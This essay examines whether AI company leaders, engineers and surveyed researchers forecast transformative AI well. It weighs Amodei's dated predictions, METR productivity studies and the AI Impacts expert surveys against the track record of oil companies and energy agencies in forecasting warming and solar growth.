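An AI company's leaders know what it plans to spend. Data centres take a year or two to build and reserve, so in 2026 a chief executive already knows roughly how much computing power the company will have in 2027. Leaders also know about adoption, so the second premise is only partly true of them. Anthropic sells to banks and drug companies, and Amodei told Patel that its revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. But his customers aren't a fair sample of the economy. Software developers are among the quickest to adopt AI, and a hospital that has bought nothing doesn't appear in his sales figures.

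Leaders may know less about the technology than outsiders assume. When Patel asked about the engineering needed for models to handle much longer documents, Amodei said it was "at a level of detail that I'm no longer able to follow", though he had known it in the days of GPT-3, a model from 2020. So a leader may have to learn the state of the research from engineers, who may in turn learn about the budget from him. Both know far more about their own company than about its rivals.

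### Builders as forecasters

The third premise is too strong if it means that builders can't forecast. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that in 2019 and 2020 he and some colleagues at OpenAI predicted that models would keep getting better at all kinds of tasks as companies trained them with more computing power and data. They had run the experiments and could extend the trend. They correctly expected that within five years the models would help write code and earn billions of dollars.

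But this success was picked out after the fact. Amodei says that many people inside and outside OpenAI didn't accept the hypothesis, and he told Patel that in 2019 he thought it was about 50/50. Plenty of skilled builders must have expected otherwise, and few of them now run leading AI companies, so interviewers seldom ask them what they predicted. A chief executive's past success is some evidence of his own judgment, but not much evidence of the judgment of builders in general.

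There is also evidence that skilled people misjudge how AI affects their own work. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on software projects they already knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI tools on each task. Sarma and colleagues report that the developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

These developers were estimating something they had just experienced in their own field, which should be easier than predicting what AI will do to an economy in 2035. But there were only 16 of them, they were using AI tools rather than building them, and the tools of early 2025 are long out of date. We can't infer from the trial whether AI speeds up programmers now, but it gives us reason to be cautious about programmers' impressions of the effect. Much of what outsiders hear about AI speeding up AI research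 consists of such impressions.

When Patel asked Amodei about the trial, Amodei replied that within Anthropic the gain was "really unambiguous". He said the company was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and could see its productivity in the new models it launched every few months. A launch shows that the team is productive, but not how much AI helped, because nobody sees how long the same launch would have taken without it. Patel also asked why, if coding models help so much, the company with the best one doesn't pull ahead of its rivals. Amodei answered that the advantage was still small but growing. He estimated that coding models made the whole process 15–20% faster, up from perhaps 5% six months before.

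From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked for their impressions of how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. When METR asked about speed, the median was 3 times. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as an interactive dashboard that would have taken days to make but isn't very important to the project.

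METR itself doubts the size of these figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Seven respondents reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions, and in the two cases where METR could inspect publicly available work, it was confident that they had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more accurate or too cautious, and METR leans weakly towards the former.

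Looking back, respondents thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time METR was timing developers and finding that AI slowed them down. These were different people answering a different question, so both results could be right, but I suspect the respondents remembered the benefit as somewhat larger than it was. METR suggests that AI companies that want to know how much AI is speeding up their research should ask managers or people who study productivity, rather than the engineers doing the work.

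### When builders know best

The best case for asking builders is that they have information nobody else has and partly decide what will happen. A person who has seen next spring's model needs little forecasting skill to say what it can do. A chief executive who has reserved the data centres can predict how large the next model will be partly because the decision is his. In *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark introduces a lecture he gave to economists and bankers at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund, and describes himself as both a narrator of AI progress and one of the people behind it.

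Builders decide what to attempt, but they don't control whether it works, and a company can't set its competitors' schedules. Amodei told Patel that the technology itself might arrive ten years late if several companies fell into turmoil at once, or if an invasion of Taiwan destroyed the factories that make the chips. An engineer is no better placed than a diplomat to estimate the odds of such an invasion, and probably worse.

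The case for asking builders is stronger if the decisive step is AI automating AI research. Sarma and colleagues point out that the resulting intelligence explosion could happen inside the companies before the public saw any products. Engineers would watch the change while outsiders were still studying last year's models. The companies own the records that could reveal it, such as logs of who or what wrote each piece of code. The public mostly gets researchers' own reports, and Sarma and colleagues note that these researchers have incentives to emphasise AI's contribution.

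Even with the records, seeing AI do more of the work isn't the same as seeing research speed up. Amodei told Patel that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic, yet his estimate of the overall gain was only 15–20%. He mentioned Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that explains how both can be true. If a share $f$ of a project becomes $s$ times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

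$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If writing code takes up a fifth of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes about 1.22 times as fast. Even if the code appeared instantly, the project would go only 1.25 times as fast, because choosing experiments and waiting for results would take as long as before. An engineer whose own job is writing code would see a dramatic change, even though the company as a whole had sped up by only about a fifth. Sarma and colleagues add that more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its present pace, as the easy improvements run out.

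The gain would grow quickly once AI could take over the remaining parts of research too. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that current measurements show much about how near this is. Most tests use tasks with easily checked answers, and the researchers see a widening gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Amodei is far more optimistic, but his remaining doubt is also about work that is hard to check. He expected AI to do all of a software engineer's coding within a year or two, and was slightly less certain about tasks like planning a mission to Mars or making a fundamental discovery.

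Builders would be the first to notice if that gap closed. Someone who believes automated research is the main route to transformative AI should therefore give lab engineers' views a lot of weight on when automated research will start, but less on how soon hospitals or power grids would visibly change.

### What a date is worth to the person who gives it

People who build AI also gain or lose from what the public believes about it. The pressure doesn't always favour early dates:

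| Pressure | Reasons to give an earlier date | Reasons to give a later date |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | A company close to AGI looks more valuable | Investors remember missed targets |
| Hiring | Ambitious people want to join in time for the decisive work | Candidates who worry about safety may avoid a company that seems to be rushing |
| Regulation | Urgency helps a company that wants new rules, or limits on foreign rivals | A company that wants to be left alone can call its product ordinary software |
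| Reputation | The first person to call it looks far-sighted | A distant date can't fail soon |

Academics face pressures too. They need grants, and a professor who has spent a career on a rival method has reason to hope that the current one stalls.

A forecaster's incentives suggest the likely direction of any error, but they don't make the forecast false. Companies have let their interests affect the evidence about AI as well as the predictions. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. Sarma and colleagues also cite research showing that outside testers often get much lower scores than developers report for the same models.

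Spending is harder to fake than a forecast, so Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was buying less computing power than some competitors if it expected a country of geniuses so soon. Amodei answered that a small error in forecasting revenue could ruin the company. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But if he ordered computing power to match and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. This is a coherent reason for caution if he is confident about the technology and unsure about its adoption. He might also say the same thing if he privately had longer timelines, and an outsider can't tell which is true from the purchases alone.

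### What became of Amodei's dates

Amodei's repeated predictions show how these pressures work. In January 2025 he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* reported that he was arguing for controls on chip exports to China. A near date makes that argument stronger, and such controls also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord quotes a more careful prediction Amodei made a month later, that such AI would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030".

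On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields were two, three or maybe four years away. He put his confidence at 70 or 80%, and said people could spend the next ten years laughing at him if he was wrong. He also predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months.

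The first deadline passed in September 2025. Amodei told Patel a few months later that the prediction had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. But he had originally predicted that AI would write 90% of the code, without limiting this to AI companies. He was also judging his own forecast, using company figures that outsiders couldn't check. The second deadline was March 2026, when he had said AI "may" be writing essentially all of the code. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) reported that AI was producing most of the code at major AI companies, which fell short of the forecast even where it should have come true first. It looks as though he foresaw his own company's future fairly well and expected everyone else to follow sooner than they did.

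The main forecast is still open. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted his view that AI more capable than everyone might be only one to two years away. He wrote in the June essay that powerful AI was likely if current trends continued for "only a year or two longer", which means between mid-2027 and mid-2028. In the 17 months after January 2025, the far end of his range moved by only about half a year, from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2028, so it isn't quite fair to conclude that the date is always one or two years off. The near end moved much more, and 2026 now looks too early.

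Amodei also used the June date to argue that governments should test the most advanced models and block the release of any that fail, as aviation regulators do with aircraft. These rules would bind Anthropic too, which is some evidence that he means what he says about the danger. It is weaker evidence about the date, since a large company can afford compliance more easily than a new competitor can.

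His more recent warnings are harder to score. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September he expected the capabilities of Anthropic's systems to be "quite scary" within six months to a year. Nobody will be able to say for certain whether that came true. The forecast about code, though partly wrong, was more useful because it had a number and a deadline.

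### Independence and inside information

Sarma and colleagues recommend making forecasting bodies independent, which is one way to counter these incentives. They would spread the work across universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships, so that it doesn't depend on one funder or country. They also worry about social ties, because forecasters and lab staff share social circles and can make the same mistakes even when no money is involved.

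People with no stake in the answer can't see the labs' unreleased models. Sarma and colleagues therefore want the labs to keep standard records of how much of their research AI is doing, and to share them with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a consortium that all sides trust. Someone outside the labs could then use these measurements to make the forecast. No lab has much reason to go first, since the records might help its competitors or alarm its regulators. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the companies could agree to start together, or that a government could arrange the exchange. Without this exchange, outsiders would have to infer the pace of research from indirect signs, which Sarma and colleagues expect to be far less reliable.

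## Is relying on AI researchers like relying on energy companies to forecast emissions?

Karnofsky compares relying exclusively on AI researchers to leaving climate forecasts to companies that research solar energy, "or oil extraction companies, depending on how you look at it".

He doesn't explain why he offers two kinds of company, but AI companies resemble both. A solar company hopes its new technology will replace an old one, so it may expect the change too soon and would probably forecast emissions that are too low. An oil company sells the product that causes the problem, so it has reason to play down the harm and to assume that customers will keep buying, and it would probably forecast emissions that are too high. An AI company is like the solar company when investors ask how soon its systems will do most office work, and like the oil company when a regulator asks how much damage those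 systems could do. We therefore can't tell from the comparison whether AI researchers' dates are too early or too late.

The other terms carry over roughly like this:

| Forecasting climate change | Forecasting transformative AI |
|---|---|
| A solar or oil company | An AI company or research group |
| What a solar panel or oil well can produce, and at what cost | What an AI system can do, and at what cost |
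| How much of each kind of energy the world uses | How much work people hand over to AI |
| How much the planet warms as a result | How much society changes as a result |

### What an energy company can and can't see

Energy analysts often split carbon emissions into four factors, using a formula called the Kaya identity after the Japanese economist Yoichi Kaya:

$$\text{emissions} = \text{population} \times \frac{\text{output}}{\text{population}} \times \frac{\text{energy}}{\text{output}} \times \frac{\text{emissions}}{\text{energy}}$$

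The equation is true by definition, because everything on the right-hand side cancels except emissions. When the factors change by only a few per cent a year, their growth rates add up to roughly the growth rate of emissions.

Suppose population grows by 1.0% a year and output per person by 2.0%, while energy use per unit of output falls by 1.5% and emissions per unit of energy fall by 0.5%. Emissions then grow by about 1% a year. If output per person grows by 3.0% instead, emissions grow by about 2% a year, even though energy technology is no different. After 30 years, emissions would be 79% higher instead of 33% higher.

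A solar developer knows most about emissions per unit of energy. An oil company also knows something about how much energy its customers need. Neither has special knowledge of birth rates or of how fast India's economy will grow.

Energy companies can use other people's forecasts of population and economic growth. BusinessGreen's *BP predicts post-Paris 'transition to a lower-carbon future'* reports that the oil company BP expected emissions to grow by 0.9% a year, down from 2.1% over the previous 20 years. BP expected the world economy to grow only slightly more slowly than before, so most of the change had to come from using less energy per unit of output and emitting less carbon per unit of energy. The contents page of *World Energy Outlook 2010*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises energy-consuming countries, also lists population and economic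 growth among its assumptions.

It is sensible for forecasters to borrow assumptions, but if they all borrow the same one and it turns out to be false, they will all be wrong together. According to Carbon Brief, a climate news site, BP, Shell and most major energy agencies expect energy demand to keep rising with population and income.

Someone who forecast emissions perfectly would still need climate science to forecast warming. Oceans and forests absorb part of the carbon dioxide, and the rest traps heat. If its concentration in the air rises from $C_0$ to $C_1$, the extra heating in watts per square metre is about

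$$5.35 \times \ln\left(\frac{C_1}{C_0}\right)$$

A doubling of atmospheric CO2 therefore adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, whatever the starting level. How much warming this produces depends on clouds, water vapour and the oceans. If one scientist thinks a doubling warms the planet by 2°C and another thinks 4°C, their warming forecasts will differ by a factor of two even if they agree on emissions. An engineer's experience of drilling wells would not settle which scientist is right.

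AI has no accepted equivalent of the Kaya identity, but a crude version shows the same problem. The share of the economy's work that AI does is the share it could do, multiplied by the fraction of that work that employers give it. If AI could do 60% of the work and employers give it a tenth of that, it does 6%. If they give it a fifth, it does 12%, without any change in what AI researchers do. Forecasting this share would still leave open its effects on wages, growth or politics, just as forecasting emissions leaves open how much warming they will cause.

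### ExxonMobil's forecasts of warming

ExxonMobil's climate forecasts were about as good as anyone's, so running an oil company did not leave people unable to forecast climate change. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections* (2023), searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by the company's scientists. Twelve of these, dating from 1977 to 2003, contained 16 temperature projections in total. The researchers compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 or the end of the projection if that came first.

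The researchers called a projection accurate if the difference between its warming trend and the real one was small enough to be statistical noise. Ten of the 16 projections (63%) passed. Some documents gave separate projections for high and low levels of carbon dioxide, and when the researchers counted each graph or table only once, 10 of 12 (83%) passed. After they corrected for differences between projected and actual carbon dioxide levels, 75% passed by either count.

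The company's scientists projected an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 academic and government studies from roughly the same period. Supran and colleagues also scored each projection's skill, where 100% means perfect agreement with observations and zero means no better than assuming that temperatures wouldn't change. Models that the company's own scientists built or ran averaged 72% or 75%, depending on the measure, compared with 69% for the independent studies.

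Seven of these 16 projections came from a single model, so they are not 16 separate successes. A projection with wide error bars also passes the test more easily than one drawn as a single line. Two of the three researchers disclose that they have given expert input to lawsuits against fossil fuel companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell shares in them. This is a reason for caution about their account of the company's motives. It matters less for the numbers, which anyone can check against published graphs and temperature records.

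ExxonMobil learned to forecast warming through its own climate research programme, not by extracting oil. Its scientists worked with academic co-authors on 11 of the 16 projections. Karnofsky's point that forecasting is a distinct activity therefore still holds, because the company forecast well after hiring people to do it. An AI company could likewise publish excellent timelines by employing economists and forecasters, but training models wouldn't by itself equip its engineers to produce them.

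The company's executives told the public something else. In 1988, an internal memo recommended that Exxon "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 1999, the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models weren't good enough. Exxon's scientists had estimated in 1982 that the higher concentration would cause an extra 1.3°C of warming.

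The company's own scientists weren't unusually uncertain either. Supran and colleagues put the uncertainty in those scientists' average projection at 21% either way, compared with 16% for independent scientists. The company's scientists never suggested that human-caused warming might not happen.

Some of this knowledge was public at the time. Five of the twelve documents were peer-reviewed publications, and the projection with the highest skill score, 99%, appeared in a 1985 volume from the US Department of Energy. A diligent official could have learned a great deal from ExxonMobil's scientists that year, but its chief executive's statements in 2000 would have misled them badly. The company's financial interest seems to have greatly distorted its public statements but done little harm to its research. An AI company's technical papers and internal forecasts, where available, therefore deserve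 more weight than its executives' interviews as evidence of what the company thinks.

### Solar power and the energy outlooks

Energy forecasters did much worse with solar power. In the main scenario of the IEA's *Renewable energy outlook* (2012), a chapter of that year's *World Energy Outlook*, the world's solar capacity grew from 67 gigawatts in 2011 to just over 600 in 2035. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) put actual capacity at about 2,800 gigawatts by the end of 2025, more than four times the 2035 projection with ten years still to go. The world added over 600 gigawatts in 2025 alone. China installed nearly 370 of those, although the scenario had projected that it would have only 113 gigawatts in total by 2035.

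The comparison is similar for electricity generated as for capacity, which can overstate solar power's contribution because panels produce nothing at night. The IEA had projected that solar would generate 846 terawatt-hours in 2035. *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), from the energy think tank Ember, reports that it generated 2,778 terawatt-hours in 2025.

The IEA could fairly object that it had described a scenario, not made a prediction. Pielke, in *Hits and Misses*, defends this distinction but adds that scenarios must be plausible to be useful. He thinks the gap suggests a fundamental inability to imagine such rapid progress. This defense is harder to make for BP, which until 2018 called its main scenario the "most likely" one. Timperley (2018), in *BP significantly upgrades its global outlook for wind and solar*, reports that BP's projection of the energy wind and solar would supply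 in 2035 rose from about 1,100 million tonnes of oil equivalent in 2014 to 1,600 in the 2017 edition and 2,000 in the 2018 edition. The 2018 edition was the seventh in a row to raise BP's projections for wind and solar.

BP got regular feedback on its forecasts, which forecasters of transformative AI lack, but the feedback didn't help much. *BP's Energy Outlook* (Muttitt, 2017) shows that BP corrected its starting point every year and then forecast that growth would level off from there. Forecasters can keep updating their data without changing the assumption that caused the error.

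BP's chief economist, Spencer Dale, admitted the mistake in 2018. The price of solar power had long fallen by about 25% each time the world's capacity doubled. According to the energy news site Energynomics, Dale said BP had been surprised by how much capacity the world had added, above all because of China, rather than by how much the price fell with each doubling.

The IEA seems to have made the same mistake. It expected solar capacity to grow from 67 to 600 gigawatts, a little over three doublings. If each doubling cuts costs by 20–25%, three cut them by 50–60%, so the IEA's projected fall of 40–60% in most regions was reasonable for the growth it expected. But capacity doubled more than five times by 2025, enough to cut costs by 70–80%. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey concluded from later editions that the IEA was treating government policy as the main, perhaps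 the only, reason people installed solar panels. With policy held roughly constant, projected yearly installations stayed flat. This left out the feedback loop in which installations make panels cheaper, which leads to more installations.

Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, researchers at LUT University in Finland, studied the IEA's outlooks from 1993 to 2022 and reported in pv magazine, a solar trade publication, that the projections of energy demand had largely been accurate while those of solar power were far too low. In terms of the Kaya identity, the IEA did well on the product of the first three factors, which depend on population and the economy, but missed a big change in what determines the fourth, the factor an energy forecaster might have expected to predict best. Dale's explanation accounts for this. The fourth factor depends on how quickly people adopt a technology as well as on how good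 it is, and BP couldn't work out from the price curve what China would do.

### Did the oil companies believe their own forecasts?

Critics of the oil companies explain the errors less charitably. Muttitt (2017), writing for the campaign group Oil Change International in *Don't Believe the Oil Companies' Phoney Forecasts*, calls the outlooks self-serving descriptions of the future the companies want investors and governments to believe in. In 2005, ExxonMobil projected that wind and solar would supply 1% of the world's energy by 2030, a share they reached in 2012. An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2016), drawing on *Private Empire*, Steve Coll's history of ExxonMobil, traces the company's outlook to its public relations department, which wanted to reach "informed influentials" such as policymakers and financial analysts.

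That origin makes the outlook suspect, but forecasters outside the oil industry were just as wrong. According to Inside Climate News' *Solar Energy Boom Sets New Records, Shattering Expectations*, the US government's energy statistics agency forecast in 2006 that the United States would have 0.8 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2016. The country ended up with 46 times as much. Frank Wouters, who took part in a 1995 study of solar power's prospects, recalls in *Cracking the code* that its most optimistic scenario was 11.3 gigawatts worldwide by 2010. The actual figure was 39, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV could increase six-fold by 2030*. S&P Global reported that when a journalist asked Dale whether the growth of wind and solar had surprised BP, he answered "Massively" and challenged the journalist to find anyone it hadn't surprised.

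The IEA may be an imperfect test of how forecasters behave without a commercial interest. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that the United States set it up in the 1970s partly to scare importing countries into buying less oil, and that it is still institutionally inclined to convince the world that oil demand will keep growing. Chatham House adds that other forecasters tend to follow the IEA's lead. If BP did so too, its agreement with the IEA about solar power adds little evidence beyond the IEA's own forecast.

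Lack of bias did not make forecasters accurate either, and ignoring every interested party would have meant ignoring the best forecasts of renewable energy. According to critics quoted by Energynomics, these tended to come from Greenpeace and other environmental groups, which badly wanted renewable energy to grow, and even their forecasts were slightly too low.

To show that BP was insincere, someone would have to find internal solar forecasts that were higher than the ones it published. Investigators have found similar evidence about ExxonMobil, whose executives denied the warming that its own scientists had projected. Muttitt's case against BP rests instead on the pattern of its errors and on its executives' speeches, and he credits BP with being more open than most forecasters about its revisions. BP's solar forecasts are therefore good evidence of ignorance but only weak evidence of dishonesty.

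These errors don't show that forecasts of new technology are always too low. Pielke points out that nuclear power has fallen short of the IEA's scenarios for meeting climate goals since 2010, though those scenarios describe what meeting the goals would require, not what the IEA expects. Even solar installations may be levelling off. The IEA's 2025 outlook has the world adding an average of 540 to 650 gigawatts of solar a year until 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. That is close to the 2025 level. The IEA was wrong to forecast flat annual installations for many years, but it could be right this time. The industry body SolarPower Europe expects installations to fall by 8% in 2026, according to pv Europe, which would be the first decline in over two decades.

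### Where AI differs from energy

Supran and colleagues could check ExxonMobil's projections against 18 independent projections and decades of temperature records, because climate science existed outside the oil companies. AI forecasting has little comparable evidence, so an outsider would struggle to catch a forecast that was wrong or insincere. This makes relying only on AI companies riskier than relying only on oil companies.

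It also makes Karnofsky's advice harder to follow. A government that distrusted ExxonMobil in 1990 could ask a climate scientist at a university. Karnofsky imagines a world where greenhouse gas emissions had only recently begun to rise and the field of climate science didn't exist yet, to explain why people shouldn't wait for a field of AI forecasting to mature. He doesn't consider whom a government should ask in that world. The oil companies' scientists might well have been the best source available, and ignoring them because of their employer would have been a serious mistake.

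Many AI researchers are academics with no product to sell. They are more like university physicists who study solar cells than like an oil company. Those physicists have grants to protect but no oil sales, so there is less reason to suspect them of hiding what they know. However, they still can't say how fast India's economy will grow. The comparison therefore suggests much less bias when the AI researchers are academics, but the argument from the Kaya identity applies to them in full.

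AI builders also have more direct influence over what they forecast than energy companies do. No energy company can choose the world's population or economic output, and even ExxonMobil is one supplier among many. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, so their plans are worth knowing, but they could also use forecasts to bring about the future they want.

Muttitt describes BP doing something like this. Dale argued that governments could cut emissions more effectively by making petrol and diesel engines more efficient than by supporting electric cars. BP's forecast that few people would buy electric cars seemed to support him, but it was low partly because it assumed little government support. If governments had followed his advice, they would have helped the forecast come true. Early dates for AGI that attract investors also help themselves come true, but by speeding the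 technology up.

The most important difference may be that AI could speed up its own development. Solar power has a much weaker feedback, in which panels get cheaper as factories make more of them, and even that was enough to make the IEA's projections wrong year after year. Cheaper solar power also has little effect on population and a limited one on economic output, so an energy company's expertise covers only part of the Kaya identity. AI that could do research and help organisations adopt it would change several of the factors in a forecast at once, so the people building it would understand far more of that forecast than any energy company understands of an emissions forecast.

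The possibility that AI will speed up AI research favours asking AI researchers only if they can forecast that effect. Solar analysts had decades of price data showing that costs fell by 20–25% with each doubling of cumulative capacity, and most of their forecasts were still badly wrong. AI researchers have no comparable record of how much faster research goes when AI does more of it.

The comparison shows only that when an outcome depends on several factors, someone who understands just one of them can't forecast it well alone, and people who know about the others can improve the forecast. This justifies Karnofsky's word "exclusively", provided the other factors are uncertain and somebody knows something about them. Someone who believes AI will quickly automate both research and its own adoption could reject even this, because the technology would then determine nearly everything else.

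An energy company can understand its product and still misjudge how fast people will adopt it, as BP did. It can also forecast the consequences well and deny them in public, as ExxonMobil did. These examples can't show that AI researchers are biased or bad at forecasting, because that depends on what the researchers themselves have forecast and how it turned out.

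## How well considered are the forecasts that AI researchers give in surveys?

Sandle (2026) reports, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is an opinion about policy, and for dates people still mostly turn to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She wrote in AI Impacts' FAQ in October 2025 that the 2024 results were coming soon, but AI Impacts had still not posted them on its blog in May 2026. Sarma and colleagues still used the 2023 figure in their April 2026 review of the field.

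The 2023 answers are three years old, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think today. They are more useful for testing Karnofsky's claim that AI researchers don't seem to be thinking very hard about the question.

### Who answers, and what they see

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues emailed every researcher they could find who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. The invitation gave the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. The team first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The group offered money responded much more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone.

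No respondent sees the whole survey. A computer assigns questions at random, so 1,714 people gave usable answers about HLMI (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) and 774 about the full automation of labour. Because assignment is random, the groups should hold the same views on average. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the questions.

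The questions have hardly changed since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the rounds can be compared:

| Round | Whom the team invited | Even odds of HLMI by | Even odds of full automation by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at two conferences | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2047 | 2116 |

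The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by one year in six years, and then by 13 years in fourteen months. The forecast date for full automation moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. The wider pool of authors surveyed in 2023 doesn't explain these changes, because authors from the original two conferences gave similar answers to the rest.

ChatGPT came out between the last two rounds, and a real surprise can justify a large revision. But it is at least as likely that many researchers had no careful forecast, and that ChatGPT made them think about the subject. GPT-3 was already two years old in the summer of 2022, and anyone with a careful forecast would have allowed for something like ChatGPT to follow.

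Earlier evidence is weaker. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The date from the 2023 survey falls inside the 2040 to 2050 range, but this means little because the poll used a different definition and questioned different groups of people. The 95 past predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected came from people who had chosen to publish a date, who probably have stronger views than most. Surveying every author at a conference at least avoids that problem.

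### Sixty-nine years between two nearly identical events

The 2023 dates for HLMI and for full automation are 69 years apart, and it is hard to see how one person could believe both. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, such as reading scans, cutting, and deciding when to stop. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of the surgeon's, and everyone else's. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, which means that for any year $t$

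$$P(\text{full automation by } t) \geq P(\text{HLMI by } t)$$

The researchers' averaged answers imply a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027, but a 10% chance of full automation only by 2037, even though the definition of full automation is slightly easier to meet. It requires only that someone could build the machines.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, which has been more than sixty years in all three published rounds. They note that respondents may see jobs and tasks as less closely connected than the definitions imply. A respondent might think a job involves more than its tasks, such as taking responsibility when things go wrong. That could justify some delay, but the definitions already exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself.

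Another difference is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, but this can't explain much of the gap. The HLMI curve passes 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so it should be at roughly 30% in 2037. Researchers gave full automation only a 10% chance by then. For the assumption to explain that difference, they would have to think there was about a two in three chance of a disaster halting AI research before 2037, which hardly anyone believes.

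The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated and estimated when that would happen, so they had a hard case in mind when they reached the main question. People who got the HLMI question weren't asked these questions first, and may have pictured a generally clever machine without considering whether it could do a job like rewiring a house.

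If so, the people who answered 2116 had thought harder about what "every" means, and 2047 may be too early for HLMI as the survey defines it. But the answers to another question give some support to the earlier date. The team asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If an area covered a third of the distance in ten years, it would need another twenty at the same speed. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years that researchers gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for full automation. This calculation assumes a steady pace, although 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers and only 17% said the first. It also covers only their own areas, while HLMI requires human-level performance even in the slowest one.

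### Asking for a year or for a probability

A smaller change of wording also moved the dates. Half of the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. A person with a settled forecast should give consistent answers to both versions, because each answer is a point on the same curve of probability over time.

The people asked to choose years put even odds in 2040, 17 years away, while the people asked to choose probabilities for fixed dates put them in 2057, 34 years away. Fixed dates also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022. The published date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight, and a different weighting would have changed it.

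Averaging thousands of answers doesn't solve this. Individual errors tend to cancel out in a large group, but an error that everyone shares does not. If $b$ is the shared error, $\sigma$ is the typical size of the individual errors and $n$ is the number of people, the typical error of the average is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

The answers to the two wordings were 17 years apart, so at least one must be wrong by 8.5 years or more. If all respondents share an error of 8.5 years and individuals are typically off by another 40, the average of 100 people would be off by about 9.4 years and the average of 1,714 people by about 8.6. Surveying the whole profession would hardly reduce the error further.

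The change between survey rounds is more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because each round used the same question wordings in the same proportions. Researchers did come to expect HLMI sooner. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

### How much thought the answers had behind them

Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much thought they had given to when HLMI, or something like it, would arrive. Only 7.6% chose "a great deal", and 10.3% chose it when asked about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The others may still have considered these subjects. In the question about social impacts, "a great deal" meant that the subject was a particular interest, and the next option down, "a lot", was for people who had thought enough to have their own views.

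The survey left respondents little time to think about their forecasts. Grace and colleagues estimate that the median respondent finished in 16 minutes. In that time, respondents answered questions about either high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or the automation of occupations, gave three estimates for each of four tasks, and answered several questions about risk. That probably left a minute or two for the date of HLMI. The $50 payment was generous for the time involved, but it didn't depend on how carefully people answered.

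More thought may not have changed the answers. Grace compared people who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of advanced AI with the whole group, and both gave a median probability of 5% to human extinction or something similarly bad. Those who had thought a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. Grace correctly concludes that enthusiasts didn't drive the result. The comparison also suggests that years of interest in the subject don't change people's first impressions much, perhaps because there is so little firm evidence. But she compared estimates of risk, and the pattern might not hold for forecasts of dates.

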